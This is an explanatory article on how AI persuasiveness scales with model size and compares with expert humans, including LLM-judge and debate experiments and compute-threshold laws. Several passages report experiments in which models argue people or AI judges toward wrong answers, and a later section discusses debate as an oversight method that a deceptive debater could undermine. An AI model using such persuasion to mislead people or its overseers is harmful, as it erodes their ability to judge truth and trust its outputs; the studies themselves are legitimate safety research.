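persuasion rate = change in share who agree / (share reached × share who did not already agree).

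Suppose 60% of people support a policy, and a campaign that reaches a tenth of the population raises support to 60.5%. The persuasion rate is 0.005 / (0.1 × 0.4) = 12.5%, meaning the campaign won over one in eight of the people it reached who didn't already agree. This rate depends heavily on the assumed reach. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric, estimates a rate of 0.94% if the rhetoric could have reached everyone and about 9.45% if it could have reached a tenth of people. Small effects in campaign studies are therefore weak evidence about how persuadable an attentive person is.

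Getting people's attention is less of an obstacle for a company whose chatbot they already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and nobody has to recruit them through ads.

### Telling a human limit from a model limit

Each kind of limit would leave a different pattern in the data.

| Reason the effect stops rising | What researchers should see |
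|---|---|
| End of the rating scale | The effect keeps rising among people who start with low agreement |
| Strong prior beliefs | The effect levels off lower on familiar issues than on unfamiliar ones, for every persuader |
| Lack of attention | The effect rises again when researchers pay people to read carefully |
| Limit of the model or format | A different model, post-training method or format moves similar people further |
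| Limit on any argument | Very different persuaders all stop at about the same effect, even with attentive people who have room to move |

An experiment could test directly whether a plateau in persuasion is due to the model. Participants would talk with one model until their opinions stopped changing. Researchers would then randomly assign half of them to continue with that model and half to switch to one with different post-training. If the second model changed opinions further, the plateau would have been a limit of the first model. If neither model did, researchers could try a third model, a spoken conversation or a skilled human persuader.

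A human limit would become more plausible each time a later persuader failed to move people further, especially if that persuader supplied more information or participants rated its arguments as stronger. A single clear success would show that people had not yet reached their limit. The British experiments provide similar evidence, although from separate groups of people. The newer version of GPT-4o was about 3 points more persuasive than the older one, so the older version's 8.6 points were not the most that people would move.

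## Superhuman persuasion and what the trends predict

In text conversations, leading models already persuade people better than the human experts researchers have tested. But no experiment has come close to showing that a model can talk almost anyone into almost anything, and if the measured trend with scale continues, models won't gain that ability in any realistic time.

### What counts as superhuman

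In the weaker sense, a model is superhuman at persuasion if it has a larger persuasive effect than human persuaders under the same conditions. Whether a model meets this definition depends on which humans it is compared with. Suppose a model moves opinion by 9 points, while ordinary people recruited online average 5, those paid a bonus for success average 7, and trained experts average 8. If the best expert achieves 10, the model is superhuman compared with the average member of each group but not compared with that expert.

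No experiment can fully test the claim that a model is more persuasive than every human. Researchers can't recruit everyone, and the best persuader for a particular listener may be a close friend or a family doctor.

In the stronger sense, superhuman persuasion means being able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything. This standard is absolute, so a model could out-persuade every human without coming close to meeting it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, later retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI models were clearly more persuasive than expert humans. But even on policies that debaters had picked as easy to argue for, about half of the opponents still did not come to agree.

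### Forecasts since 2023

In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). He gave no date or comparison group. By May 2026, when the expert experiments ended, AI had reached superhuman persuasion in the weaker sense, for text conversations with strangers. Whether this happened well before superhuman general intelligence can't be judged until people agree that the latter has arrived.

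In a later interview, recorded in October 2025, Altman discussed why accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than an intentional takeover (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). The experiments on persuasion and scale don't test accidental persuasion, because the researchers always told the models to persuade.

Elon Musk's forecast is closer to the stronger sense. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes an October 2026 post in which Musk predicted that super-persuasive superintelligences would win over many people at once, perhaps including himself. The prediction is untested because such systems don't yet exist.

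The British conversation study predicted a gain of 1.59 points from a tenfold increase in training compute, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a similar figure of around 1.8. Nobody has tested either number on larger models under the original conditions. In December 2025, David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author of the British study and of another on chatbots in election campaigns, told AFP that further work could investigate the "upper limit" of AI persuasion and the performance of newer models (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). The expert experiments have since tested newer models, but the upper limit is still unknown.

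In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) expects AI's persuasive power to be limited for the foreseeable future because it is hard to get people's attention and then to change views they already hold. The evidence is stronger for the difficulty of getting attention, since opponents in the British experiments changed their views more than the average participant.

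### Claude against paid persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ordinary people who earned rewards for persuading. In the main experiment, 888 of the 1,242 participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with Claude or with one of 354 human persuaders. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, chosen at random. Quiz takers could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they had a reason to resist bad advice.

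| Persuader | Correct answers when steered towards the truth | Correct answers when steered away from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

When arguing for the truth, Claude raised quiz accuracy by about 12 percentage points, compared with 8 for the human persuaders. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude lowered accuracy by about 15 points, and the humans lowered it by 8. The scaling curves measure agreement on a 0–100 scale, so these changes in quiz accuracy can't be placed on them.

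Claude's success rate began about 13 points above the human rate, but this lead shrank by about 1 point with each question of the quiz, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Liu and colleagues suggest that people complied less once they noticed that the AI was unreliable. A model that persuades people in one conversation may therefore do less well with those who have had time to judge its reliability.

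The result also varied between models. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 outperformed the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers. That comparison is less reliable because the follow-up had no human persuaders of its own.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude succeeded partly by expressing more conviction. Another possibility is that it wrote more. Claude sent 9,027 messages averaging 29.4 words, while the human persuaders sent 3,538 averaging 13.3, so Claude wrote nearly six times as many words to the same number of people. The expert experiments better support the second explanation, because their models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for words that express confidence or doubt did not reduce the models' lead.

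### The experts in the 2026 experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues chose much stronger human opponents. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking with a human or a machine. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

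The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions. To find talented amateurs, the team first held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people competed to persuade strangers, and invited back roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

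| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | £24 an hour, bonuses and prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, the same prizes, issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Championship debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, bonuses, the same prizes, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
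| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | The same pay, 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The top tournament performers and the debaters also earned up to about £15 per conversation, depending on how well they did relative to the AI. The leads come from slightly different analyses, so the 4.1-point lead after coaching should be compared with the 6.0-point lead before coaching, which comes from comparing debaters only with the models in the same experiment.

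Selected and paid amateurs did better than ordinary people, and debaters did better still, so the test seems to pick up differences in skill. This makes it harder to dismiss the models' lead as a quirk of the test.

An average could hide a few unusually persuasive people, so the team also estimated each persuader's effect. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with the models' average of 13.9. However, the method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average because individual results are noisy. If individual answers varied by 20 points after adjustment for starting opinions, a debater with 20 conversations would have a margin of error of about 9 points. A second analysis without this pull found only three of 318 estimates significantly above the AI average, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance. The experiments may have missed an exceptional persuader,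 but the debaters as a group were clearly less persuasive than the models.

### Coaching and the tie at human speed

The debaters then had two four-hour sessions to learn from the models that had beaten them. They could chat with the AI, read its instructions and review their own conversations, which were marked with how much each listener's view had changed. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point.

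The debaters wrote about 10 more words per message and made 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The course lasted just eight hours, so humans may be able to learn more from AI, but copying the models' approach did not quickly close the gap.

When the team held the models to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' replies, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This suggests that the models win because they can deliver far more text in the time available, not because they have found a kind of argument that people can't use.

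Listeners' ratings are consistent with this. On a 0–100 scale, the restriction took about 12 points each off ratings of argument strength and of how much listeners felt they had learned. It lowered ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only about half as much.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The reported increase implies that coached debaters made between 4 and 5 claims per conversation, while the restricted models made about 12 and did no better. The debaters may have been slightly more persuasive at a given number of claims. They may have chosen their facts better, or each extra claim may matter less than the one before.

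The unrestricted result is the relevant one for text chat, because a campaign that uses a chatbot has no reason to slow it down. The restricted result may be the better guide to spoken conversation, since a model that speaks can't deliver 300 words in under a second.

### Donations

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change an opinion without giving anything up. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The only model was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

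Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues described the advantage as nearly threefold in June 2026 and as more than threefold in the November revision. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect is uncertain, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Holding Claude's lead over the canvassers at 14.7 pence, the ratio could be anything from about 2.3 to about 11 across that interval. The lead is more precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

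Claude persuaded more people to give something and also got larger gifts from those who gave. This makes it unlikely that the models' advantage is limited to raising questionnaire ratings. However, the stakes were very low, and people were giving away money they had just received. When the team offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, it found no remaining effect of either Claude or the canvassers.

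### Objections to the comparison with experts

Typing puts human experts at a disadvantage. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute (54 words in 95 seconds), while people commonly speak at around 150. The software also stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues needed the ban on pasting to keep out AI-written text, but acknowledge that such rules may have slowed the human persuaders. They also point to research in which video gave political messages only a small advantage over text. Experts could still be more persuasive in spoken conversation, but a direct comparison is needed to find out.

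Debaters might also be the wrong experts, since they train to impress judges rather than persuade strangers. Including canvassers partly addresses this, because they persuade strangers for a living, though normally in person. Style doesn't seem to explain the gap either. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts. The models' lead over these persuaders was 6.0 points, about the same as elsewhere.

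None of the human persuaders knew their listeners. A trusted friend's arguments may count for more than a stranger's, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's advantage may not extend to such relationships. Much everyday persuasion happens between people who know each other, so this is a serious gap in the evidence for any claim about "any human".

The AI's lead also shrank considerably over time. At the follow-up months later, the models' remaining effect was 1.9 points, still significantly larger than the human persuaders' 0.4, but a 1.5-point lead is too small to change many people's minds on its own.

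Tadepalli accepts that models win in experiments but calls this "easy-mode persuasion", because participants have agreed to pay attention. He looked for effects in the 2026 US midterm elections and found little. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Another campaign sent voters messages from a chatbot, and only 1.7% responded.

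The response rate is good evidence that chatbots struggle to get attention, but the election result is much weaker evidence about how persuasive they are. If that 1.7% all moved by 13 points on a 0–100 scale, the average among targeted voters would move by about 0.2 points, too little to detect given a four-point polling error. The advertisements also weren't conversations, the format in which models have beaten experts.

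Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. Saving a quarter to a half would matter to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the difference in hourly price between canvassing and chatbot time.

### Why weak scaling can go with a lead over experts

Models beat championship debaters even though ten times the compute adds less than 2 points. These findings are compatible because the slope measures only how fast persuasion rises with scale, while the comparison with humans depends on the level models have reached. Suppose human experts move opinion by 8 points. A series of models that has reached 13 points is well ahead of them even if it gains only 1 point per tenfold increase in compute, and a series that has reached 5 is still behind even if it gains 4.

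If the line is straight, the compute at which models draw level with a human group is

C* = C × 10^(−lead / slope),

where C is the compute of a current model. With the 4.6-point lead over debaters and the pooled slope of 1.59, the exponent is about −2.9, so a model with roughly one 800th of the compute would tie with them. This is only an illustration, because the lead and the slope come from different experiments and the models in the expert experiments had different post-training.

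The calculation does show why a shallow slope makes it hard to date when AI overtakes humans. The debaters' effect was 3.6 points larger than that of ordinary people, and on the pooled slope, a model needs about 180 times the compute to gain that much. Two researchers who agree about the curve could therefore disagree by years about when models became superhuman, if one compares models with debaters and the other with ordinary people.

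Whether a model counts as superhuman depends as much on the test conditions as on which humans it is compared with. The tie with the coached debaters shows that a model can be superhuman in a chat window but only match experts in a slower format, even though its scale is the same.

### A yearly forecast

A slope becomes a forecast once it is combined with an assumption about how fast training compute grows:

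yearly gain = slope × log₁₀(yearly growth in compute).

If compute grows fivefold a year, the pooled slope gives 1.59 × 0.70 ≈ 1.1 points a year from scale alone. The slope's interval gives a range of 0.7 to 1.5, and the slope for chat-tuned models gives about 1.3. The estimate rises more slowly than the growth rate, from about 0.8 points a year at threefold growth to 1.6 at tenfold growth.

The forecast changes if the curve flattens or post-training improves. For a flattening curve, suppose that persuasion now rises as steeply as the pooled line but can never exceed 14 points. Starting from the 10.6 points of the leading models of early 2025, one such curve is

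effect = 14 / (1 + 0.32 × e^(−0.62x)),

where x is the number of tenfold increases in compute since then. The limit of 14 is arbitrary, and so is the extra point a year from post-training in the last column.

| Years of fivefold growth | Straight line | Curve with a limit of 14 points | Straight line plus 1 point a year from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| 3 | +3.3 | +2.3 | +6.3 |
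| 5 | +5.6 | +2.9 | +10.6 |

The straight line and the flattening curve differ by 0.1 points after one year, far too little for any existing experiment to detect. After five years, they differ by 2.7 points.

Post-training is the larger uncertainty. GPT-4o became 3.1 points more persuasive between its August 2024 and March 2025 versions. On the pooled line, matching that gain would take nearly three years of compute growing fivefold a year. Such gains are hard to forecast because they depend on what developers choose to train for, and a later update could also reduce persuasiveness.

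If models gain 1.1 points a year and human experts do not improve, the models' 4.6-point lead over the debaters would double in about four years. Persuasion in the stronger sense is much further away. Moving a typical listener from 10 to 90 on a 0–100 scale is an 80-point shift, and the models in the expert experiments averaged 13.9 points. On the pooled line, closing that gap would take about 60 more years of fivefold annual growth in training compute, ending in a training run some 10^42 times as large as today's. If post-training added another point a year, it would still take about 31 years. Anyone who expects models to persuade almost anyone of almost anything soon must therefore be relying on something other than this trend, such as a new training method or the effect of talking with the same model every day for years.

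## Persuading AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that either rates its own agreement before and after reading an argument or decides which side won. Stronger models often persuade AI judges more, sometimes by a wide margin, but the margin varies so much between judges that it is poor evidence of how people would respond.

Researchers use AI judges mainly because they are cheap. The British conversation experiments needed tens of thousands of paid participants, while an AI judge can rate thousands of arguments for the cost of running it. The low cost also makes it practical to train a model by trial and error to persuade. In other settings, a model is the actual audience, such as when one AI agent negotiates a price with another or a model judges a debate between two others. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) treats persuasion as a basic process in groups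 of agents and tracks how one agent's attempt to change beliefs spreads through the group. OpenAI's payment and phrase tests also used a model as the target.

### Two sizes instead of one

In experiments on people, only the persuader's size varies. With an AI judge, the listener has a size too. A simple way to include both is

effect = a + b × log₁₀(P) + c × log₁₀(L),

where P is the persuader's parameter count and L the listener's. The scaling curves for people estimate only b. If every agent in a group moves to a model ten times larger, persuasion between them changes by b + c. Suppose b is 2 points and c is −3. Larger models then persuade any given listener better, yet persuasion within the group falls by 1 point, because the new listeners are harder to move.

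The equation assumes that b is the same for every listener and that listeners become steadily easier or harder to persuade as they get larger. The available experiments cast doubt on both assumptions.

### Different persuaders and one fixed listener

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had seven models argue for 475 claims to the same listener, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The claims came from four collections of human debates and arguments, including Anthropic's. The persuader sent either one message or three, with the listener replying between messages.

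Cheng and You's measure, persuasion gain, comes from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how a sender influences someone's decision by choosing what information to reveal. The gain is the sender's payoff after the message minus the payoff before it. They set the payoff equal to the listener's support for the claim, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), so the gain is the change in that rating. One step equals about 17 points on a 0–100 scale. Unlike a persuasive effect, the gain doesn't subtract the change in a control group.

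| Persuader | Gain after one message | Gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Cheng and You conclude that persuasion improves with model size. The top and bottom of the table fit that conclusion. After three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 had moved the listener by the equivalent of 21 points and Qwen2.5-7B by about 4.

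But size explains the gains in the table less well than it first seems to. The larger Llama model has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller one, yet their gains differ by only 0.02 steps, or about 0.3 points on a 0–100 scale. In the British experiments, the chat-tuned Llama3-70B was 2.8 points more persuasive to people than Llama3-8B. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, roughly half as many as Llama-3.3-70B, but its gain was almost three times as large. It is also a reasoning model, so its post-training is very different. The sizes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are unknown.

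The results also depend on the listener. Cheng and You tested DeepSeek-R1 and a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on three listeners with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. These are the gains after three rounds:

| Listener | Llama-3.2-3B as persuader | DeepSeek-R1 as persuader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 1.27 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.81 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.26 |

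DeepSeek-R1's advantage is four times as large with the Llama listener as with the Qwen listener. A study that used only Qwen2.5-7B as the listener would have found a much flatter trend from the same persuaders. The 3-billion-parameter model achieved a larger gain with Mistral-7B than DeepSeek-R1 did with Llama-3.1-8B.

Training made the small model more persuasive without increasing its size. Cheng and You rewarded Llama-3.2-3B for raising the Llama listener's rating, and its gain with that listener rose from 0.21 to 0.38, close to the 8-billion-parameter Llama's 0.42. Its gain also rose by about 0.2 to 0.3 with Mistral-7B as the listener, but by less than 0.1 with Qwen2.5-7B.

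### Listener size in the Qwen1.5 family

Roy's master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), varied the size of both persuader and listener. The experiments included four Qwen1.5 chat models with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model played invented people, such as a Ghanaian fisherman or a Russian AI researcher, and argued for or against statements from a collection of propaganda. Another model, playing a different person, was the listener.

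Roy measured the listener model's belief by asking it five differently worded questions about each statement and recording the probability it gave to each possible answer. The persuasion score compares these probabilities before and after the argument, using a statistic called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if nothing changes and grows as the difference increases.

Among the Qwen models, the 7-billion-parameter listener was persuaded most. The 14-billion-parameter listener was hardly persuaded, with scores of about 0.01 or less against several Qwen persuaders, compared with 0.14 when the 7-billion-parameter model was both persuader and listener. Making the persuader larger had little effect and sometimes slightly lowered the score. Susceptibility rose and then fell with listener size, so no single value of c fits even the Qwen family.

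Roy suggests that a mid-sized model may understand complex arguments without having beliefs stable enough to resist them. That is possible, but four models are too few to establish a peak, and Alibaba may have post-trained the larger model differently. The 14-billion-parameter model also looks less resistant when persuaders from other families are included. Across all nine persuaders in the thesis, it was only the fourth most resistant listener, behind the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The 7-billion-parameter model remained the easiest Qwen model to persuade.

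The score also ignores direction. A shift in a listener's probability of answering "yes" from 50% to 70% gets the same score as a shift from 50% to 30%, so an argument that backfires counts as persuasive. A listener might also score low because it gives nearly all its probability to one answer from the start, which reflects how the model expresses confidence as much as how it responds to arguments.

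Even with these problems, Roy's results agree with Cheng and You's that the listener is important. Across all nine models, average scores ranged from about 0.04 for the most resistant listener to 0.25 for the least resistant. The most effective persuader scored only about 26% higher than the weakest Qwen persuader.

### Debates with an AI judge

In the experiments described so far, the judge heard only one side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a short story. Only the debaters could read the story. Software marked which of their quotations came from it, and the judge chose an answer after seeing three rounds of short arguments.

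Khan and colleagues rated the debaters as chess players are rated, using only how often the judge chose their answers. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) / 400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of debates, and a lead of 200 means winning 76%. The researchers didn't need to know the right answers to calculate these ratings, so they could later check whether more persuasive debaters made the judge more or less accurate.

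The tournament had 20 debaters, built from four language models. Some wrote several arguments and submitted the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive, and some revised their arguments after criticism. The choice of underlying model affected the ratings most, and GPT-4-Turbo did best. When two copies of the same debater argued against each other, the judge was more accurate if the debater had a higher rating.

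The reason is that persuasive debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between the model's ratings when defending the right answer and the wrong one. By the formula above, 76% accuracy corresponds to a gap of about 200 points.

With a single adviser, the relationship was reversed, and more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate. If the adviser is equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer,

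accuracy = ½ × (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected).

Suppose half the answers an AI judge sees are right, and a more persuasive adviser raises its acceptance of right answers from 80% to 90% and of wrong answers from 50% to 80%. The judge's accuracy falls from 65% to 55%. If the adviser always succeeded, accuracy would be 50%, no better than chance. Whether greater persuasiveness helps the judge find the truth therefore depends on whether an equally skilled opponent argues the other side.

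Khan and colleagues also compared judges and found that GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo at every level of debater skill. Its decisions produced larger differences between the debaters' ratings. A more capable judge therefore responds more to good arguments and less to bad ones, so the same debaters' ratings can differ more when a stronger model judges them.

These experiments are dated because models have improved greatly since GPT-4-Turbo. The relationship held across the range of debaters tested, but Khan and colleagues give reasons why it might not hold for stronger ones. Their debaters had more information than the judge only because they could read the story, while future models may also reason better than their judges. The models' training had also inclined them towards honesty. Without verified quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent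 a different story.

### Whether AI judges can stand in for people

In 2024, Anthropic tried to automate its human study by having models rate how far arguments changed their views. The models' scores did not correlate well with people's. Anthropic suggested that models might favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding needed to judge persuasion.

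Each of these faults would distort a scaling curve differently. A judge that agrees with everything flattens the curve, because weak persuaders do almost as well as strong ones. Mistral-7B may be an example, since even the 3-billion-parameter persuader raised Mistral's rating by more than one step with a single message. A judge that favours its own arguments raises its own score on the curve. Llama-3.1-8B was both a persuader and the listener in Cheng and You's main comparison, which might help explain why it did nearly as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A judge with poor social understanding could add noise or respond to the wrong features.

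The problem persists in newer models. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, the forum used in OpenAI's percentile test. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. The models played the role of the poster and judged each reply separately.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

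κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The scores ran from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because half the replies had succeeded, chance agreement is 50%, so even GPT-5.5 matched the human outcome only about 59% of the time.

The models also differed greatly in how often they accepted the replies. The published error rates imply that GLM-4.7 accepted about 33% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite about 80%, although the two were about equally accurate. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than they did with people, so averaging several models' verdicts would not remove the errors they share.

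Longer replies persuaded both people and AI judges. But people responded better to replies that brought in new material, while AI judges preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. People also responded to assertive language, which had no clear effect on the AI judges. If larger persuaders mainly add new information, these judges might underestimate their advantage.

Perfect agreement was impossible in this test, because each outcome records one person's reaction, and another reader might have reacted differently. A poster may also have ignored a good reply. The low scores therefore overstate how badly AI judges would predict the average reaction of many readers, which is what matters for a scaling curve. The differences between what persuades people and what persuades models are harder to dismiss, because they appear across thousands of replies.

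In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tracked how people's opinions changed during a conversation with GPT-5 by having them rate their agreement after each of its messages. In an analysis of 84 people, about half barely changed their ratings, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reverted. Ordinary language models told to act as listeners did not reproduce these patterns, and they were too easily swayed by a deliberately naive persuader.

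The researchers built an alternative listener that stores the strength of several related beliefs as probabilities and updates them by fixed rules. It uses a language model only to interpret arguments and write replies. It scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for an ordinary model. However, another language model gave these scores, so they depend partly on models being able to recognise human behaviour. More importantly for scaling, changing the simulated listener changed the ranking of leading models as persuaders, which makes the ranking uncertain and any estimate of how quickly persuasiveness grows with scale even more uncertain.

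Some evidence supports using AI judges. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), simulated jurors reproduced several findings from legal psychology, including the persistence of first impressions. Forty-five people who reviewed transcripts for Cheng and You thought the AI listener had changed its view in a reasonable direction 77% to 85% of the time, depending on the round. But they judged whether its reactions looked plausible, and did not report how much the same arguments had changed their own views.

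The debate experiments provide a more direct comparison, because Khan and colleagues used both human and AI judges.

| Judge | Accuracy with no help | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The AI judges ranked the three formats in the same order as people did, but they benefited much less from a single adviser. AI judges may be good enough to find large differences between formats or methods. The gains from scale in human experiments are only a few points, however, and these results don't show that AI judges can measure differences that small.

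### A steep curve for AI judges and a shallow one for people

The same set of persuaders can produce a steep curve with an AI judge and a shallow one with people if the two audiences respond to different things. Suppose a tenfold increase in size gives a model's arguments two more units of useful information and five more units of polish. The slope is then

(2 × response to information) + (5 × response to polish).

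If people gain 0.6 points of agreement per unit of information and 0.1 per unit of polish, the slope is 1.7 points. If an AI judge responds to information as people do but gains 1 point per unit of polish, its slope is 6.2 points for the same arguments. An audience that ignored polish and responded weakly to information would have a flatter curve than people do. The Llama-3.1-8B listener seemed to have a flatter curve than people when the persuaders were the two Llama models.

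Persuasiveness could also scale differently for AI judges and people because of how long they pay attention. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, even meaningless padding swayed the listening model. If larger models write more, their extra text might keep swaying an AI judge after people have stopped reading.

The choice of outcome measure can also make a curve look steep. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) counts how often a model reverses its answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose a model's belief would have to move 5 points on a 0–100 scale for its answer to reverse. By the yes-or-no measure, a persuader that moves it 4 points fails and one that moves it 6 points succeeds, although their effects differ by only 2 points on the scale.

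If larger models are only slightly better at persuading people, that is therefore little reassurance about systems in which AI agents persuade one another. A steep curve for AI judges also doesn't imply that people will soon be much easier to persuade. Researchers could measure both slopes on the same arguments by using the 720 public messages from the single-message experiment, which already have human results. They would ask AI judges of several sizes to rate their agreement with each policy, with and without the message, and fit the difference against the logarithm of the size of the model that wrote the message. If the judges' slopes were close to the human figure of 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, AI judges would be a much more credible way to test new models cheaply.

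## What weak scaling implies for compute thresholds and misuse

Several laws place extra duties on developers of models trained with especially large amounts of compute. If persuasiveness rises only slowly with compute, these laws may leave out models that persuade almost as well as the ones they cover. This criticism is largely right about the effect of a single conversation, but it is less convincing about total harm, which also depends on how many people a model reaches.

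### Compute thresholds in current law

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a class meant for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Regulators presume that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold. Providers may contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

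The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the AI Act that summer but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* confirms.

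California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, sets a compute threshold ten times higher. The statute, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

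New York has largely copied this approach. The governor signed amendments to the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same compute threshold and revenue test as California's law.

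| Law | Compute line | Status in late 2026 | Covers political persuasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Yes, as part of harmful manipulation |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In effect since 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |

The two American laws would do little about political persuasion even if their compute thresholds were much lower. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control. A model that changed votes would not meet this definition, though one that defrauded people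 on its own could, because the listed crimes include theft by false pretences.

### The argument from weak scaling

The case against relying on compute thresholds has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A compute threshold singles out the riskier models only if risk rises with training compute.
2. Persuasiveness rises only weakly with training compute.
3. Developers and users can make a small model about as persuasive as a much larger one.
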